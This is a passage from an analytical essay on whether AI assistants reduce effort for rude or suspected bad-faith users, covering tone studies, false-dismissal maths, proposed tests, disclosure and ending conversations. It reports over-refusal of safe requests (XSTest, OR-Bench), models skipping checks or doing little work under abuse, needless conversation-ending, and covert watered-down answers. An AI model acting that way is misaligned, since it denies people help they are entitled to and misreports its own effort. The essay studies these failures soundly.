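It wasn't very repeatable either. When the same researchers reran the test in February 2026, GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite openings and 82.6% with very rude ones, according to their second paper, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026). They also ran a larger test of four models on 570 questions from 57 subjects, and added flattery and threats to the tones. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) later used the same questions, but rewrote the openings and told the models to reason step by step. The table compares the two tests.

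| Model | Best and worst tone, first test | Gap in accuracy | Best and worst tone, step-by-step test | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Neutral, threatening | 2.1 points | Rude, neutral | 1.2 points |
| GPT-5 nano | Neutral, threatening | 11.1 points | Very rude, polite | 0.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Threatening, neutral | 1.3 points | Neutral, rude | 2.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Polite, flattering | 12.5 points | Neutral, rude | 3.0 points |

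No model had the same best tone in both tests, and for two of them the best tone in one test was the worst in the other. The largest gap in the table came from Flash Lite, which did much worse with flattery than with insults. These results give little support to advice to be rude or polite to an assistant. The two very large gaps shrank when the models reasoned step by step, which suggests that reasoning may make answers less sensitive to the tone of the question, though the change in the openings could also have contributed.

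Other studies haven't settled the matter. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very rude prompts with neutral or very polite ones for GPT, Gemini and Llama models. The very rude prompts did worse in 27 of 36 comparisons, generally by a small margin, and none of the differences for Gemini was statistically significant. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara, 2026) assessed 22,500 prompts and replies in three languages for qualities such as depth, clarity and conciseness, and found that the effects of politeness depended on the language and the model.

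Nearly all of these tests leave out the situation where rudeness is most likely to matter, which is when a rude message doesn't explain the problem. A multiple-choice question is still complete and clear with an insult in front of it. But when someone types "why are you so useless" after getting a mangled table, the assistant needs to look back at the table and work out what went wrong. An assistant could skip that work without failing any of these tests.

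### Output length and checking

Some of the studies measured how much the models wrote, which is closer to effort. In the study by Yin and colleagues, models summarised news articles in English in two or three sentences. The summaries became shorter as the prompts became less polite, but their similarity to human-written summaries stayed about the same. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but not GPT-4, wrote more again when the prompts were rudest. A slightly shorter summary that keeps the main points isn't worse, so this doesn't show that impolite users lost anything.

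Kumar and Dobariya counted output tokens in their step-by-step test. The rude opening reduced GPT-4o's average output to 223 tokens, from 270 with the neutral opening, and slightly improved its accuracy. It also reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's output, from 800 tokens to 725, but lowered its accuracy from 90.1% to 87.7%. Flash Lite also became less accurate, although it wrote 35% more.

The rude opening also included instructions to answer immediately and not give "any extra text", so a model that wrote less may have been following those instructions rather than reacting to the rudeness. A fair comparison would need a rude opening that doesn't hurry the model and a polite one that does. The distinction may not matter much for terse users, because people with customers waiting do write things like "just answer" and still want the right answer.

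Flash Lite's written answers give the most direct evidence of lost effort. On 25 questions, it was wrong after the rude opening and right after the neutral one. In about 20 of these, it chose a plausible wrong option, often because it had taken a shortcut. It tended to finish by checking all the options after the neutral opening, but often skipped this check after the rude one. On a physics question about a launch from a moving truck, it applied a standard formula in 435 tokens after the rude opening and got the wrong answer. After the neutral opening, it used 10,358 tokens for a full derivation and got the right one.

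Another of these questions, on business ethics, was missing some of its text. Flash Lite replied that the answer couldn't be determined after the rude opening, but after the neutral one it worked out what the missing text probably said and chose correctly. This resembles the difference between giving up on a user's badly written message and trying to work out what they meant.

These are hand-picked cases from one small model, and rudeness didn't always hurt its answers. The overall gap of 3.0 points is 17 questions out of 570, so Flash Lite must also have gotten eight questions right after the rude opening and wrong after the neutral one. Nobody has published a similar reading of those eight. Still, developers should look for a habit of skipping the final check in a model's work.

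### Angry users in real conversations

In most experiments on rudeness, researchers insult a model before it has done anything, whereas real users have usually been given a reason to be rude. The company Searchable analysed 8 million messages sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026). American users had their problem resolved 24% of the time when they insulted the chatbot and 35% of the time when they didn't, according to 葉's *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (2026).

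Hard problems can cause both the anger and the failure, so these numbers aren't proof that rudeness directly makes answers worse, although 24 Канал presents them that way. According to 葉, 52% of the hostile messages followed an answer that was wrong or made up, ignored the user's instructions or misunderstood the request. Another 8% came after the chatbot had refused or lectured the user. A chatbot that has already failed at a task is more likely to fail at it again, even if the user asks politely.

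Suppose that chatbots resolve 40% of easy problems and 15% of hard ones, whatever the user's tone. If 80% of calm users have an easy problem, chatbots will resolve 35% of calm users' problems (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15%). If only 36% of insulting users have an easy problem, chatbots will resolve 24% of theirs (0.36 × 40% + 0.64 × 15%). These made-up numbers reproduce Searchable's gap exactly, even though no chatbot does less for users who swear.

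Anger can also make a problem less likely to be solved for reasons unrelated to the assistant's effort. Someone who types only "you idiot" hasn't said which column of the table is wrong, as a calm user might have. An angry user is also more likely to give up before the next attempt, even if it would have worked.

An assistant might also be doing less for these users. Researchers could test this by taking real conversations that had gone wrong and continuing each one twice from the same point, with the same complaint but an insult in only one version.

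## Counting false dismissals and deciding how many are tolerable

An assistant that reduces its effort for some users will sometimes choose the wrong ones. Three numbers measure its accuracy. The false dismissal rate is the share of sincere users who get reduced effort. The missed bad-faith rate is the share of bad-faith users who still get full effort. Precision is the share of users given reduced effort who are in bad faith.

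In a hypothetical example, an assistant receives a million messages, each from a different user, and 2% of them are in bad faith. A detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The assistant puts less effort into helping everyone flagged.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad faith | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Sincere | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

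Even with a missed bad-faith rate of 10% and a false dismissal rate of 5%, precision is only 18,000 out of 67,000, or about 27%, so nearly three in four flagged users are sincere. Overall accuracy doesn't show this problem. The detector classifies 94.9% of the messages correctly, but a detector that never flagged anybody would classify about 98% correctly.

Precision is low because bad faith is rare. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same point about software that detects computer break-ins, where the false alarm rate limits performance. In the example, catching every bad-faith user would raise precision only to 29%, while cutting the share of good-faith users wrongly flagged from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 79%.

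The same detector's precision also depends on how common bad faith is where the assistant works. If 20% of messages were in bad faith, as they might be in some public threads, precision would be 82%. If the share were 0.9%, Zeng and colleagues' estimate for mistreatment of chatbots (not quite the same thing), precision would be 14%.

The calculation is easier with odds. Before any flag, the odds of bad faith in the example are 2 to 98. A bad-faith user is 18 times as likely as a sincere one to be flagged (90% against 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 18. They become 36 to 98, a probability of 27%. A detector trained on equal numbers of trolls and sincere users starts from even odds and would give a probability of 95% for the same message. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a formula for converting a probability from one mix of cases to another. The formula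 works only if nothing but the mix has changed, so the sincere users in the training data must write like the sincere users the assistant meets.

### When doing less is worth the risk

Let p be the probability that a user is in bad faith, F the cost of a false dismissal, and W the cost of a full answer wasted on someone who doesn't want it. Scaling back costs (1 − p)F on average, and full effort costs pW. Scaling back is therefore the cheaper choice only when

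(1 − p)F < pW, which rearranges to p > F / (F + W).

If a false dismissal is ten times as bad as a wasted answer, the assistant should scale back only when the user is more than 10/11, or 91%, likely to be a troll. Even a user who is 85% likely to be one should get a full answer, and a single flag puts the likelihood at only 27%. Scaling back for all 67,000 flagged users would prevent 18,000 wasted answers but cause 49,000 false dismissals, which are as bad as 490,000 wasted answers, so the developer would be much better off without the detector.

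Elkan warns that people often measure such losses from inconsistent starting points. A table supplied with one well-known bank loan dataset lists a loss of 1 for turning away a good customer and 0 for turning away a bad one, although the bank has the same cash either way. A developer would make a similar mistake by counting the computing saved on trolls but not on sincere users who get a thin reply. If scaling back saves s either way, and a sincere user loses L from the thin reply, then W is s, F is L − s, and the threshold becomes 1 − s/L.

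At the prices used earlier, scaling back saved about 16 cents a reply with GPT-6.2 Astra. If a false dismissal wastes ten minutes of someone's time, and their time is worth $15 an hour, L is $2.50 and the threshold is 94%. With the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, where scaling back saved 1.2 cents, the threshold is 99.5%. For a question about chest pain, where a careless answer might do $1,000 of harm, it is 99.98% even with Astra. These figures leave out the attention a troll gains and any embarrassment to the developer, both of which would lower the threshold. Because L varies so much, one threshold can't suit every message.

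Researchers who screen volunteers' work face a similar choice. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of how people judge sycophantic AI, used a model to check whether participants had made a real attempt at writing an email. The study set a high threshold for rejecting drafts by instructing the model to accept those that were short, disorganised or full of mistakes, and to "prefer valid=true" when uncertain.

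### Why three flags may be no better than one

An assistant could wait for more evidence. If each flag is independent of the others, a second flag multiplies the odds by 18 again and brings the probability of bad faith to 87%. A third brings it to 99%. With a 91% threshold, the assistant would reduce its effort after three flags in three messages. It would catch 73% of the bad-faith users who wrote that much, and wrongly dismiss one sincere user in 8,000.

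Independence here means that a sincere user who gets one flag is no more likely than other sincere users to get another. This is unlikely to hold for a detector that reacts to style, because it will keep flagging the same terse users. The table shows the results if some sincere users write in a way that always triggers a flag, while the overall rate of wrong flags stays at 5% and flags on bad-faith users remain independent.

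| Sincere users who always get flagged | After one flag | After two flags | After three flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 87% | 99% |
| 1% | 27% | 59% | 60% |
| 5% | 27% | 25% | 23% |

In the bottom row, the probability of bad faith falls with every flag, because the detector always flags the terse users but sometimes misses trolls. In the middle row, it peaks at 60% after three flags and then falls, so it never reaches a 91% threshold.

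Doctors know the problem from screening. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* warns that repeating a test under the same conditions may not give an independent result, and recommends a different test where one exists. The same caution applies here. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* suggests trying a range of correlations when nobody has measured the real one. Elkan describes the same fault in naive Bayes classifiers, which treat every clue as independent and usually report probabilities too close to 0 or 1. They still tend to rank cases in the right order, so he recommends finding the cut-off by experiment instead of trusting the reported probabilities.

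Two quite different detectors can also make the same mistakes. When Zeng and colleagues checked messages that only the moderation classifier had flagged for harassment or hate, 8.1% were aimed at the assistant. The figure rose to 35% for messages that their list of hostile wording had also flagged, but most of the other messages flagged by both were erotica and role-play full of swearing.

An assistant could test for something other than wording, such as whether the user responds to the content of an answer or whether an earlier reply had failed.

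### What a clarifying question has to achieve

The assistant can also ask the user a question before deciding. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose that an AI agent should ask only if the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the drawbacks of asking. To estimate the improvement, the agent imagines the possible answers, works out the best action after each, and compares the average result with the expected result of acting now.

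Suppose 80% of sincere users give a usable answer to a question such as "Which part is broken?", and 30% of bad-faith users make up a usable one. The rest send another jibe or leave. A usable answer then multiplies the odds of bad faith by 0.375, and anything else multiplies them by 3.5.

After one flag, the probability that the user is a troll is 27%, and the question is useless as a test of sincerity. Even the worst reply raises the probability only to 56%, below the 91% needed to justify dismissal, so the assistant should give full effort whatever the user replies. After two independent flags, the probability is 87%, and the reply can change the decision because a jibe raises the probability to 96% and a usable answer lowers it to 71%. Asking the question reduces the average cost from 0.87W, the cost of the best choice without it (full effort), to 0.52W. Half of that remaining cost comes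 from trolls who invented an answer and half from sincere users who didn't give a usable one. The question is therefore worth asking if it costs less than 0.35W, which on Astra is under 6 cents, or about 13 seconds of somebody's time at $15 an hour.

The same rule applies in medicine, where a test is useful only if its result is likely to change the treatment (*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*). *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer turned this rule into two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. For the question about the broken part, the corresponding thresholds are 74% and 96% if asking has no downside, and closer together if it has one.

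Few users will fall in that range, but a question can also settle what a user wants. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people ask for clarification when their best guess risks a substantial loss compared with knowing the answer. The owner of the shop page might want unrated products at the bottom of the list or off the page altogether, and a wrong guess could hide new stock. That question is worth asking even if the owner's sincerity isn't in doubt, and the reply also provides evidence of good faith with no extra effort.

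Dong and colleagues tested their rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The experiments included unclear requests but no users who wanted to waste the agent's time.

### What to borrow from tests of over-refusal

Setting a sensible threshold requires measuring how often an assistant currently dismisses people. The closest established methods come from research on over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one.

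*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that use alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. It also has 200 unsafe questions made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, for example by replacing the process with a person. The unsafe questions are needed because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. The researchers attributed this to oversensitivity to particular words. The same method could test whether an assistant wrongly dismisses questions because they contain words like "lol".

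Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger benchmark, *OR-Bench*. They had a language model write harmful requests and then rewrite them as harmless ones that still looked suspicious, and three other models voted on which were safe. The resulting 80,000 prompts include a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, and 600 toxic prompts serve as a check. Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones (rank correlation 0.89). A developer who looked only at the toxic prompts would have judged the strictest models best.

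A test of false dismissals should likewise report both errors side by side, but it can't generate prompts the way *OR-Bench* did. A model can judge whether a request is harmful by reading it, but the text of a generated "fix it" can't show whether its imaginary author was sincere.

The larger problem is that these tests can count a useless answer as a success. Röttger and colleagues scored any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, "regardless of how accurate or relevant the answer is", which made sense for their purpose. But the lazy repair of the shop page, which hides the division error and leaves the page crashing, would also count as full compliance.

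Some newer grading rules are stricter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it seems helpful but withholds the core information. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) uses four grades, depending on whether a reply fulfils none of the request, offers an alternative, fulfils part of it, or fulfils all of it. Either rule would catch an assistant that dodges the question with general advice, but wouldn't reliably catch the bad repair, because it looks complete until somebody runs it.

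Even plain refusals are hard to count automatically. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a search for typical refusal phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, but a judge found 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, the phrase search undercounted refusals, finding 7.0% to the judge's 11.5%. On the hard *OR-Bench* prompts, a separate filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Opus 5, and the model itself refused only another 6.2%. A test of false dismissals also needs to separate the model's mistakes from those of a filter or router, since retraining the model won't fix the latter.

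### The closest benchmarks

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure false dismissals directly, but a few come close.

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, had a language model play users who want to book trains or change orders. Some write in full sentences, and some write "Book train, 2". Others lose their temper, but only after the agent has failed or kept them waiting, which is more realistic than an unprovoked insult. The researchers reran any conversation in which the simulated user hadn't supplied all the necessary information. They scored agents on whether the final booking records were exactly right, so a polite but useless reply got no credit. The agents did significantly worse with these difficult users. The test doesn't show whether the agents tried less hard or misunderstood, and the simulated users' "incomplete" messages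 include ones cut off halfway ("I want to res") as well as brief ones.

*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses test conversations that begin with a harmless request and grow more insulting over five turns, while the task stays the same. In the last turn, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 never announced that they were ending the conversation for good, so a count of outright refusals would rate them equally. But Grok did some visible work on the task in 44 of 48 conversations, GPT-5.5 in 38 and Opus 4.8 in only 8, although Opus offered further help in all 48. Guey and colleagues didn't grade the quality of the work, and the judges saw only the last message and reply. The test users were also far more hostile than people who are merely terse.

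Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaChatBench*, come closest to measuring whether people got what they needed. They gave 806 tasks to simulated users with different habits and preferences, which the assistant could learn only from the conversation. They graded whether the assistant met each user's needs separately from whether it completed the task. In 43.8% of the coding conversations that produced a working program, the assistant left at least one need partly or wholly unmet. In customer service, users who doubted themselves had the highest average score for task completion and the lowest for having their needs met, because assistants could complete the task without checking the fact the user was worried about.

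Some of these simulated users are brief. GPT-5.5 got 69% on 29 proof problems with a concise, independent student and 86% with one who liked examples. This gap of five problems is one of the largest in the study, but brevity may not be the reason for it, because the simulated users differ in several ways at once. Deng and colleagues also don't score needs that the user never expresses, which a good assistant would work out for a terse user.

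*SpecEval* (2025) checks whether models follow their developers' published rules, including one against condescending or dismissive language. That rule concerns tone, so an assistant could pass with a warm reply that it had barely thought about.

### A test for false dismissals

A better test would establish what people need before collecting their messages. Researchers could recruit people with a real problem, such as a spreadsheet that won't add up, and write down with them what a good reply must achieve. Each person would then ask for help in their own words, however few. The researchers would pair each request with a polite, fluent version and add a third version with an insult or a "lol".

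All the versions must contain the same information. If the polite one names the broken column, the terse one needs an attachment that shows it. A change in tone also mustn't add instructions, as it did when Kumar and Dobariya combined rudeness with a demand for an immediate answer.

Each version of a request should be run many times, because replies vary by chance. If the assistant meets the need in 900 of 1,000 polite requests and 850 of their terse versions, the gap is 5 percentage points. That gap could come from 50 pairs where only the terse request failed, or from 80 such pairs, which would be worth reading, and 30 where only the polite one failed.

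Some of those failures will be misunderstandings. To distinguish them from reduced effort, researchers should record how much hidden reasoning, searching and checking went into each reply. Kumar and Dobariya found that tone changed the length of a model's output by up to 44%, but they had switched off hidden reasoning in the Gemini models, so their figures for those models don't measure how tone affects hidden reasoning. If an assistant opens fewer files and skips the tests when "lol" is added to an otherwise identical request, the difficulty of the task can't explain the difference.

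The test also needs real bait from people who can say what they wanted from the assistant. Existing collections seldom record the sender's intent, but people who have posted a chatbot's embarrassing replies might donate the conversations. Graders would judge whether the reply gave the baiter anything to post and how much effort went into it. Without bait, an assistant that gives everyone full effort would get a perfect score, though it might deserve that score with F at ten times W.

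Graders should see the stated need and the reply, but not the user's message, so that its tone can't influence them. They can run code and check bookings directly. For everything else, a written standard matters more than how capable the judge is. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found that models grading exam answers didn't favour long ones when the grading guide included the official answer. Without that answer, scores rose by 7% of full marks and the judges' reliability fell sharply. Asking a model whether the user would be satisfied is a poor substitute for a written standard. In *UXBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 recognised only 61.5% of the bad replies, even with high reasoning effort.

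*NoeVera* (2026), a study of AI systems that run experiments, offers a workable routine for the rest. Two judges from different model families graded every reply without knowing which system wrote it, a third settled large disagreements, and people regraded a sample. The researchers also removed six grading items that rewarded using a tool instead of using the evidence correctly, and adjusted the scores to a common reply length. Reports on tests of false dismissals should include scores with and without that adjustment, since a thin reply may be worse because of what it leaves out.

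Results should be broken down by group, including people who write in dialect or a second language, since earlier studies found gaps there. What counts as a good reply depends on the product. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) gives the example of a tutoring bot, which may rightly withhold an answer that a customer-service bot should give. Each group also has to be large. If an assistant dismisses none of 300 sincere users, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 9,800 people in the example of a million messages. If it dismisses none of 30, the rate could be almost 10%.

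Finally, the conversations should continue for several turns. A user who gets a thin reply may write "still broken" or something ruder, and the assistant may then give a better answer or take the anger as proof of bad faith. Researchers should count how many extra messages each person needs and how many people never get what they came for. Those counts would also let researchers estimate the harm a false dismissal does, instead of guessing that F is ten times W.

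## Short answers, redirection, stated limits and ending the conversation

An assistant that doubts a user's sincerity has roughly five options. From mildest to strongest, it can give a brief but full answer, answer the literal question without responding to any provocation, redirect the user to another subject, state a limit, or end the conversation. If the user was sincere after all, the harm depends on which option the assistant chose. A shorter answer may do no harm, but abruptly ending a long conversation can lose the user an afternoon's work.

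### What each response costs a sincere user

A brief but complete answer takes barely less effort than a long one. When a user types "lol prove it" about 0.999..., the assistant can call the number x, point out that 10x is 9.999..., and subtract x from 10x to get 9x = 9, so x is 1. That gives a baiter who hoped for a long, earnest defence little worth posting, while a student still gets the proof and can ask whether it is legitimate to subtract endless decimals. Many users like short replies anyway. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses" among the improvements in a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant. Brevity does harm when the assistant leaves out something the user needed, such as the sentence telling the shop owner where unrated products now appear on the page.

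If a message contains both a question and a provocation, the assistant can answer one and ignore the other. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, gives two examples. In one, a user insists that they will be punished unless the assistant picks a side in a debate. The approved reply is a joke about flipping an imaginary coin, which lands on "YES". In the other, a user asks whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and demands only a yes or no. The approved reply is "Yes", and OpenAI counts a paragraph about the complexity of the question as a violation. The literal answer also gives a sincere user what they asked for.

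Literal answers work badly for complaints. Suppose an assistant has failed three times to fix a user's table, and the user asks "why are you so useless". An accurate account of the limits of language models answers the question but leaves the table mangled. The user can still explain which column is wrong, but after a fourth bad reply they may not bother.

A redirected user doesn't get an answer, and often doesn't find out why. Grok usually redirects trolls with a friendly reply and a harmless new subject. Suppose a worried parent asks "how many kids has this killed, be honest" about a new vaccine, and the assistant offers to explain how vaccines work. The parent may well conclude that it is hiding something. They can ask again, but a sealion would do the same, so asking again could make the assistant more suspicious. Redirection does less damage when the assistant gives a reason. In one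 of OpenAI's examples, an assistant in a recipe app tells a user who wants sports news that its area is cooking, so the user knows to look elsewhere.

When an assistant states a limit, it tells the user what it won't do and, ideally, what would change that. It might write, "You've said you only want to annoy me, so I'll keep this short. If there's something you'd like to know, I'll look into it properly." This would insult a user who never said that, but even they would know what had happened and how to reverse it, which a redirected user may not. A limit is easier to reverse if it concerns conduct. A user can respond to "I need to see the file to go further" by attaching the file, but proving their sincerity after "I don't think you're serious" is close to impossible.

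If the assistant has misjudged a sincere user, ending the conversation is the only response that stops them from correcting the mistake in that same conversation. They also lose whatever the assistant had learned from earlier messages, such as how the shop's page works or which fixes have failed, and they lose more of it in a long conversation. Zeng and colleagues found that insults and swearing become more common as long conversations go on, so the sincere users most at risk of being cut off tend to be the ones who would lose the most information.

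A stronger response can therefore do less harm than a milder one. If an assistant has misjudged a user, openly limiting its help can leave that user better off than politely changing the subject again and again.

### Telling the user

Suppose a tenant writes "landlord kept deposit what now". The assistant takes the message for idle curiosity, skips the search it would normally run, and gives general advice from memory in its usual confident tone. The tenant assumes that it has looked up the rules, follows the advice and misses the deadline for a claim. Skipping the search contributed to the harm, but so did hiding that it had been skipped. If the assistant had said "I haven't checked the rules where you live", the tenant would have had a reason to ask for a check or call a housing charity.

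An assistant that secretly reduces its effort can mislead the user even if everything it says is true. OpenAI's rule against lying covers this, because it prohibits deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. OpenAI also forbids its models to "covertly pursue goals" in ways that materially affect their choice of tools, the content of replies or the pattern of the interaction, unless someone with the authority has explicitly instructed them to. An assistant that secretly skips a search because it distrusts the user seems to break this second rule.

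Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 that describes the character and conduct it wants from the model. Under this constitution, Claude may decline all or part of a task and doesn't always have to give its reasons. But it shouldn't hand over a watered-down result while pretending to do otherwise, which Anthropic calls a form of dishonesty.

An assistant should tell the user when it has done less than the request called for, since the user would otherwise rely on work that nobody did. It doesn't need to list every search it skipped or announce that it answered an easy question quickly. A doctor likewise doesn't list the tests she didn't order, because patients expect her to skip tests they don't need, though they don't expect her to skip one because she dislikes them.

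Openness may also help trolls. Online platforms sometimes hide a spammer's posts from everyone else without telling the spammer, because the posts harm other people and a spammer who knew would open a new account. A bad-faith user with a harmless question does far less damage, and the assistant can tell them "this is the short version, and I haven't looked anything up" without revealing how it detects trolls. A baiter might post that sentence, but it would give them little to show off.

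Users can also accidentally be given less effort than they think they're getting. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the reasoning time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking after observing that users preferred faster replies. It unintentionally reduced a third setting, Extended, as well, so people who had chosen Extended for more reasoning got less than before until OpenAI restored it on 4 February. OpenAI explained the error in its release notes, but a subscriber comparing two replies would have had trouble noticing the change, and would have even more trouble noticing a reduction that affected only them.

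OpenAI's honesty rule is a default that developers building on its models can override with explicit instructions. In OpenAI's example, a company tells its bot, Fred, not to reveal that it runs on GPT-4, and Fred deflects when a user asks. OpenAI approves of the reply but warns that misleading people may break its usage policies. A developer could presumably try to instruct a model to give suspected trolls a low-effort answer without telling them.

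Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits customers from using its models to rate people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notifying them or getting their consent. A secret sincerity score for each user looks a lot like such a rating, but the policy exempts content moderation, and a developer might argue that detecting trolls is moderation.

### Experiments with abusive users

In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019), Cercas Curry and Rieser collected replies to sexual harassment from commercial assistants and other chatbots, and asked crowdworkers how appropriate each one was. Polite refusals scored well with all groups. Ratings of some other replies, such as jokes or retorts, depended on the rater's age and the severity of the abuse. The crowdworkers were onlookers, so their ratings show which replies people find appropriate rather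 than which ones improve a conversation.

*Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) measured how a social chatbot's replies affected the offenders themselves. The chatbot talked to real Alexa users and answered offensive messages by avoiding the remark, asking why the user had made it, responding with empathy or pushing back. Sometimes it also changed the topic or used the person's name. Empathy worked better than plain avoidance or pushing back, and changing the topic nearly always helped. After plain avoidance, 92% of these users offended again, compared with 43% after the best combination.

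That is a large improvement, but it supports redirection only for casual chat. People were talking to the bot to pass the time, so they lost little when the topic changed. The researchers counted further offences and measured the length of the conversation, but they did not measure whether anyone got an answer. If a user swore because the bot had misunderstood a question and then gave up on the question, this would count as a success.

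*Taming Toxic Talk* (January 2026) tested more recent chatbots, running on GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4, with people who had a record of toxic comments. The chatbots tried to get them to think about how they behaved online. The researchers worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities and invited people to take part after moderators had removed one of their comments and a classifier had scored it as toxic. Of the 893 people who agreed, some formed a control group that never talked to the chatbot, and the rest produced 553 conversations.

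About 21% of the conversations involved trolling or hostility, such as swearing, dismissive remarks or attempts at a jailbreak. The chatbots never replied angrily. Some hostile participants calmed down, while many others gave up and left. The researchers suggest that people who misbehave to get a reaction have little incentive to continue with a chatbot that doesn't give them one. This gives some support for calm replies, although the trolls who left may have gone on to harass someone else.

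Hostile openings didn't reliably predict how the rest of a conversation would go. When the chatbot asked one participant why he had written his comment, he replied with more abuse about the person he had been arguing with. The chatbot told him that name-calling wasn't productive and suggested ways to raise his concerns constructively. He replied "Sure!!!" and appeared to take the suggestions well. An assistant that ended the conversation after his first message would not have had the chance to offer them.

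Participants objected most to condescension. In the first round of the experiment, the chatbot began by asking people why they had written the removed comment. Many became defensive, and one asked whether the bot's purpose was to make them angry. The researchers then rewrote the invitation to mention online behaviour in general, made the chatbot more casual, and had it open with a broad question, either about what makes an online conversation productive or about something the person wasn't proud of having done online. Hostility fell from 29% of conversations to 11%, and signs of reflection rose from 12% to 34%.

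The difference between the two rounds may not be due to the gentler chatbot, because the researchers assigned people at random only within each round. Between rounds, they changed the invitation, the opening message and the instructions all at once, and different people took part. The mix of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also changed over the course of the study. The invitation alone could have made a big difference, because about 20% of the people invited agreed to take part in the first round and only 9% in the second.

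Given those acceptance rates, the drop in hostility could be due entirely to who accepted the invitation rather than to the chatbot's manner. If the hostility rates apply to everyone who accepted, then out of every 1,000 people invited, the first round brought in about 58 hostile participants and 141 calm ones, and the second about 10 hostile and 82 calm. The vaguer invitation could have produced that drop by putting off five in six of the hostile people but only about two in five of the calm ones. Hostile people might well be keener to accept an invitation to argue about a comment that moderators had just removed. Both the invitation and the chatbot's manner probably contributed, since participants in the first round did complain about the chatbot's manner.

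The comparisons with the control groups are more reliable because the researchers assigned those groups at random. In the following four weeks, none of the chatbots made a statistically significant difference to how toxic people's comments were or how often moderators removed those comments. These results give no sign that a better tone reforms anyone, but it may improve the conversation, which is enough for an assistant that only needs to answer questions.

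### Ending the conversation

Microsoft's Bing chatbot was an early example of an assistant that ended conversations. After its launch in February 2023, it became argumentative in some long conversations and told a journalist that it loved him. Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five exchanges. Bloomberg reported that the chatbot also ended conversations itself when asked about its feelings, saying "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation."

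Both measures treated sincere and insincere users alike. A user with a sixth question about a holiday had to start again, just like someone trying to provoke another outburst, and users who were curious about the chatbot's feelings were treated like those who meant harm. Microsoft was protecting itself more from its chatbot's behaviour than from its users, and it began raising the limit within days.

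In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests. According to its announcement, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations*, Claude should do this only as a last resort, after several attempts at redirection have failed and there is no hope of a productive conversation, or when the user asks it to end the chat. It shouldn't end the conversation if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

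The crisis exception protects the person who writes "You're as useless as everyone else, doesn't matter after tonight", but only if Claude recognises the danger. Other users whom Claude misjudges can recover quite easily. They can't add messages to the ended conversation, but they can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Editing keeps the code, documents and explanations that came before the edited message, whereas Bing's users lost theirs.

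Anthropic let Claude end conversations mainly for the model's welfare. It says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, meaning that what happens to Claude matters for Claude's own sake. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 avoided harmful tasks, showed what looked like distress when users kept asking for them, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could. Anthropic concluded that letting it leave was a precaution with little downside in case the distress was real.

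Critics can reasonably answer that these tests don't show that the model has feelings. Human writing contains many examples of people getting upset at abuse and walking away, so a model trained on it would probably imitate them whether or not it felt anything. The case for the feature partly withstands this objection, because even a small chance that the distress is real would justify a precaution with very little downside. But the feature gives the model limited protection in practice, since a determined abuser can open a new chat and carry on.

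The precaution has little downside only if models rarely leave when they shouldn't. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025), Ensign, Sleight and Fish tested a range of models on real conversations that users had previously had with chatbots. The models could leave by calling a tool, writing a set phrase, or answering a question about whether they wanted to leave. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the method.

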